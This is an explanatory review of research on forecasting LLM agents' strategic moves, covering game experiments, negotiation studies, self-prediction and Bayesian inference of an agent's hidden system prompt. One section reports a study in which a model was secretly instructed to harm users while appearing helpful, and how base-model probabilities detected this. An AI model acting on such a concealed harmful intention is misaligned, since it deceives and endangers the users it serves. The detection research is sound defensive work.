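*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) predicts language models' moves in rock-paper-scissors. Four models, all given the same prompt, played 300 rounds at a time against 15 simple programs, making 90,000 choices each. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, to find a short program that predicts each model's next move from the moves so far.

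On games not used in the search, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 49%. That is much better than the 33% from uninformed guessing, but it leaves about half the probability on moves the model didn't make. Average results were easier to reproduce. When the researchers replayed the games with the programs choosing the moves, the programs' win rates closely matched the models' own, especially against the simpler opponents.

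The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable. When Wang and colleagues refitted the numerical settings of one model's program to a second model's moves, its typical probability was at most 0.017 lower than that of the best program for the second model. The programs for human players and for the smaller GPT OSS 120B predicted these three models less well. In this game, a forecaster could therefore have used a program built for another of the three models with little loss of accuracy, but would have needed some of the target model's moves to refit it.

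A small rule change had a larger effect. Multiplying all the points by ten lowered the typical probability for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49% to 46%, although it shouldn't alter a player's strategy.

### Knowing an opponent and getting a better result

Some language models are good at exploiting simple opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors games, the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 spotted the programs' patterns sooner than human players did and won more often. But none of them could exploit the most complex fixed-pattern program.

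In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured how well models forecast an opponent's choices separately from how many points they won, because a player can win more without forecasting any better. Their models played hide-and-seek with two possible choices in each round. The seeker gains a point if both players choose the same one and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse. A player's best move is the same for any forecast above 50% that the opponent will pick a given option. If the true probability is 95%, a player who forecasts 55% therefore wins as many points as one who forecasts 95%.

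The opponents were programs, including several that estimate what the other player will do next. Xie and colleagues could compare the forecasts with each program's true probability for its next move. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Forecaster | Extra information | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to forecast | The opponent's type and settings | 23 | 11 |
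| GPT-5.4 | What the opponent currently expects | 21 | 12 |

Always answering 50% gave an error of 24 points on a similar set of games, so the fine-tuned Qwen model did barely better than that when it had to work out the opponent's type from the moves. Training it on examples that left out the opponent's description half the time reduced its squared error by 32% when it had no description, but it got worse at predicting the simplest of the opponents that form expectations.

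GPT-5.4 also chose better moves when it had the extra information. It picked the best response in 67% of decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96% when the researchers gave it the true figure. In a separate test, its estimates were off by 16 points, a larger error than the 11 points it would have got by always answering 50%.

Such knowledge is harder to use in a negotiation, because one good decision isn't enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car. They had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each row of the table shows average results over 100 negotiations. A score of 0 is no better than walking away, and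 1 is a side's ideal contract.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's result fell from about 0.39 to 0.31.

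The sellers had understood the list, and in their private reasoning they identified the buyer's main priorities correctly more often as the negotiation went on. They then tended to offer the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, for example, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much each side cared about price.

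Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Among agents with full information, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not clearly improve efficiency. The experiments used Qwen3, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models are from 2025, so newer models may make better use of the same information.

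Telling the bicycle seller's agent "the buyer's limit is probably $100" might therefore not raise the price, and might even make the agent more accommodating. A seller who trusts the forecast could instead let a separate program set the price.

### Whether a model predicts itself best

A seller with access to the buyer's base model might ask that model what it would do. In an early test of this kind of self-prediction, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. The first model still predicted itself more accurately than the second did, and its stated probabilities were more reliable. Binder and colleagues concluded that the first model had some privileged access to facts about itself.

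Later research offers a simpler explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that self-prediction is just the extreme case. They found no additional benefit from being the same model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites work by Song and colleagues in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

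If accuracy depends on similarity between models, a model closely related to the buyer's base model should predict the buyer's choices nearly as well as the base model itself. Simulating the buyer, instead of asking for a forecast, avoids relying on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

### Simulation with guessed prompts

The buyer's replies can help the seller correct its guesses about the hidden system prompt, in four steps:

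1. Write several plausible prompts and give each a starting weight.
2. Run the model under each prompt and measure how likely it is to give the reply that the buyer actually gave.
3. Multiply each weight by that likelihood, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
4. Run the model under each prompt from the current point in the conversation, and average the forecasts using the new weights.

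If *w_c* is the starting weight of prompt *c*, and *L_c* is the likelihood of the buyer's reply under it, the new weight is

w_c × L_c / Σ_k (w_k × L_k)

where the sum covers all the prompts on the list. This is Bayes' rule, and it supplies the weights P(c | m, h) that the formula for the agent's choice requires.

In the earlier example, 60% of buyers have the $60 limit and the rest have the $100 limit. The seller asks for $80, and the buyer refuses.

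| Guessed limit | Starting weight | Chance of refusing $80 | Weight × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60% | 95% | 0.57 | 93% |
| $100 | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 7% |

One refusal raises the probability that the buyer has the $60 limit from 60% to 93%. If the seller asks for $80 again, and the first refusal doesn't change the buyer's behavior, the probability of another refusal is 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.10, or about 89%, up from 61% before the first refusal.

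How much a seller can learn from a refusal depends on the buyer's base model. Suppose the buyer's agent ran on a tougher model that refuses a price of $80 in 60% of cases even when its limit is $100. The same refusal would then raise the probability of the $60 limit only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.24), or 70%. A seller who rehearsed with the wrong model would give up too early on buyers who could pay $80.

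The method can't find a limit that isn't on the list. A buyer with a $75 limit would also refuse $80. The seller would conclude that the limit was almost certainly $60, and might drop the price $15 more than necessary. The list should therefore include limits between the extremes.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies parts of this method to the game of 20 Questions, where one player thinks of something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The experimenters tell the model which secret to assume, then measure how likely it is to answer yes. They read this probability directly from the token probabilities for models without reasoning, and ask reasoning models to state it. They discard any secret that gives an observed answer a probability of 20% or less. That rule would be too strict for the bicycle seller, because it would eliminate the $100 limit after a single refusal, even though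 that limit would still have a 7% chance of being right.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses programs instead of prompts. A language model generates several programs that might describe an agent's behavior. The method weights each program by how well it fits the agent's past actions, then uses the most likely programs to predict the next action.

### How much replies reveal about a hidden prompt

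*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) provides the best evidence that replies can identify a hidden prompt. Amram gave the small open model Olmo 3 7B Instruct various secret instructions and had it answer 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. One prompt made it secretly want to harm the user but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest. Another made it secretly want to become the user's closest friend, and others made it love owls or trains. Amram removed answers that revealed the secret.

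When the same Olmo model scored the answers under each of six real prompts, it could identify every hidden intention from ten answers. This test is the second step of the seller's method with a perfect list of guesses. The result depended on using the right model. Amram also had a Qwen model score Olmo's answers, to tell those written with the secret desire for harm from those written without a secret prompt. Even with the exact prompts and 30 answers per comparison, Qwen ranked the two correctly only 61% of the time, against 50% by chance.

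Asking the model for its opinion worked much worse than measuring its probabilities. When Amram showed Olmo both candidate prompts and asked which one had produced an answer, it got the same comparison right only 36% of the time, and GPT-4.1 got it right 48% of the time. The bicycle seller should therefore measure how likely a copy is to write the buyer's replies, rather than ask the copy what the buyer's instructions probably are.

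Guessed prompts worked even when their wording was inexact. Amram reworded the prompts about owls and trains and had Olmo score the original answers again. Each answer became less informative, but with 30 answers Olmo still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Vague guesses were less useful. A description that mentioned only a hidden intention also picked out the answers of the owl lover, whose prompt contained no hidden intention, so it mostly detected whether a model had any special instructions.

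Amram's main method uses a base model in the narrower sense, the pretrained version of Olmo. Given one-paragraph descriptions instead of the real prompts, it picked the right prompt out of six 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. It separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones 94% of the time with thirty answers, and the pretrained version of Qwen did so 82% of the time. A seller who can't get the buyer's exact model might therefore do better with another company's pretrained model than with that company's finished assistant.

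Most negotiations contain far fewer than 30 replies. A refusal at $80 can be much stronger evidence of a price limit than an answer about change is of a love of owls, but a persona or negotiating style may remain uncertain until the deal is done. The pretrained model's scores also overstated the evidence, so a calculated probability of 93% may be too high. Amram found that sampling the suspected model under each candidate prompt can correct this overstatement, but sampling a different model can't. A seller who knows the buyer's base model could generate practice conversations with known price limits and check how often a calculated 93% is right.

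The start of a reply may reveal the most about a persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question as characters such as a pirate captain. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the same model gave the opening words of these answers a very low probability. The gap between the probabilities under this prompt and under the character's own prompt shrank over the next few dozen tokens, as the text made the character clear. A copy of the model that is given the real conversation may therefore pick up the buyer's cowboy manner even if the seller leaves it out of the prompt.

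*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a "detective" agent that steers the conversation to tell whether two conversations come from the same hidden configuration. If a dealer who meets the same agents repeatedly could recognise a configuration this way, the configuration's past choices would be direct evidence about its next choice.

### The closest existing test

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closest to testing the seller's problem. It forecasts the choices of 91 agents that student teams built for a competition in December 2025. All of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, but they differed in their prompts, control software and fixed rules, which the forecaster could not see. The agents played two games, one about dividing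 a sum of money that shrank with delay and one about the price of a single item.

The forecasting program learned from about 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents, each running on a different model with the same prompts, and from up to 16 past games by the agent it had to predict. It also used the internal activity of a small language model that read the conversation. The table shows how often each of three forecasters, after 16 past games, rated a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen refused one.

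| Forecaster | Dividing money | Price of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 83% | 85% |
| Program without the small language model | 79% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a prediction | 77% | 79% |

The full program also predicted the size of the next offer. When two agents divided $10,000, its typical error was $473, compared with $552 without the small language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, though from the same model family as the agents, predicted these offers less accurately than always guessing the average would have.

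An agent's own history mattered most in the game about dividing money. The program had a marker showing which past decisions came from the agent it was predicting. Without that marker, its score fell from 83% to 78% in that game and by only about one point in the other. The students' additions therefore seem to have made some agents behave differently from the general pattern, in ways the program could detect from a few past games.

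However, Shapira and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the agent's choices as an outside observer. They never gave it guesses at the agent's prompt and had it choose as the agent, so the result doesn't show how well such a simulation would have worked.

### The test that is still missing

We found no study in which the forecaster knows an agent's base model but not its configuration and simulates the agent under guessed prompts, though one may exist. Amram identifies hidden prompts but doesn't forecast choices, while Shapira and colleagues forecast choices without simulating the agents.

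The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Several hundred people would write prompts, with real price limits and goals, for agents that buy and sell on their behalf. Researchers would randomly assign each agent one of several base models, then stop each negotiation at various points and have four forecasters estimate the probability of each possible next action.

| Forecaster | Base model | System prompt |
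|---|---|---|
| Past results only | None | None |
| Wrong copy | A different model | Guessed |
| Right copy | The agent's own | Guessed |
| Full copy | The agent's own | The real one |

The difference in accuracy between the wrong copy and the right copy would measure how much knowing the base model helps, and the difference between the right copy and the full copy would measure how much knowing the configuration adds. For example, if past results alone gave 60% accuracy, the right copy 75% and the full copy 90%, knowing the model and guessing the prompt would have closed half of the gap between past results alone and the full copy.

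Both copies would need the same list of guessed prompts, written by people who had not seen the real ones. The researchers should also continue each negotiation many times from its stopping point, so that they can tell a bad forecast from an unlikely choice by the agent. Forecasts made before the first message would show how much knowing the model alone helps, and later ones would show how quickly the replies make up for not seeing the prompt. A second round could add fine-tuned agents and agents with tools.
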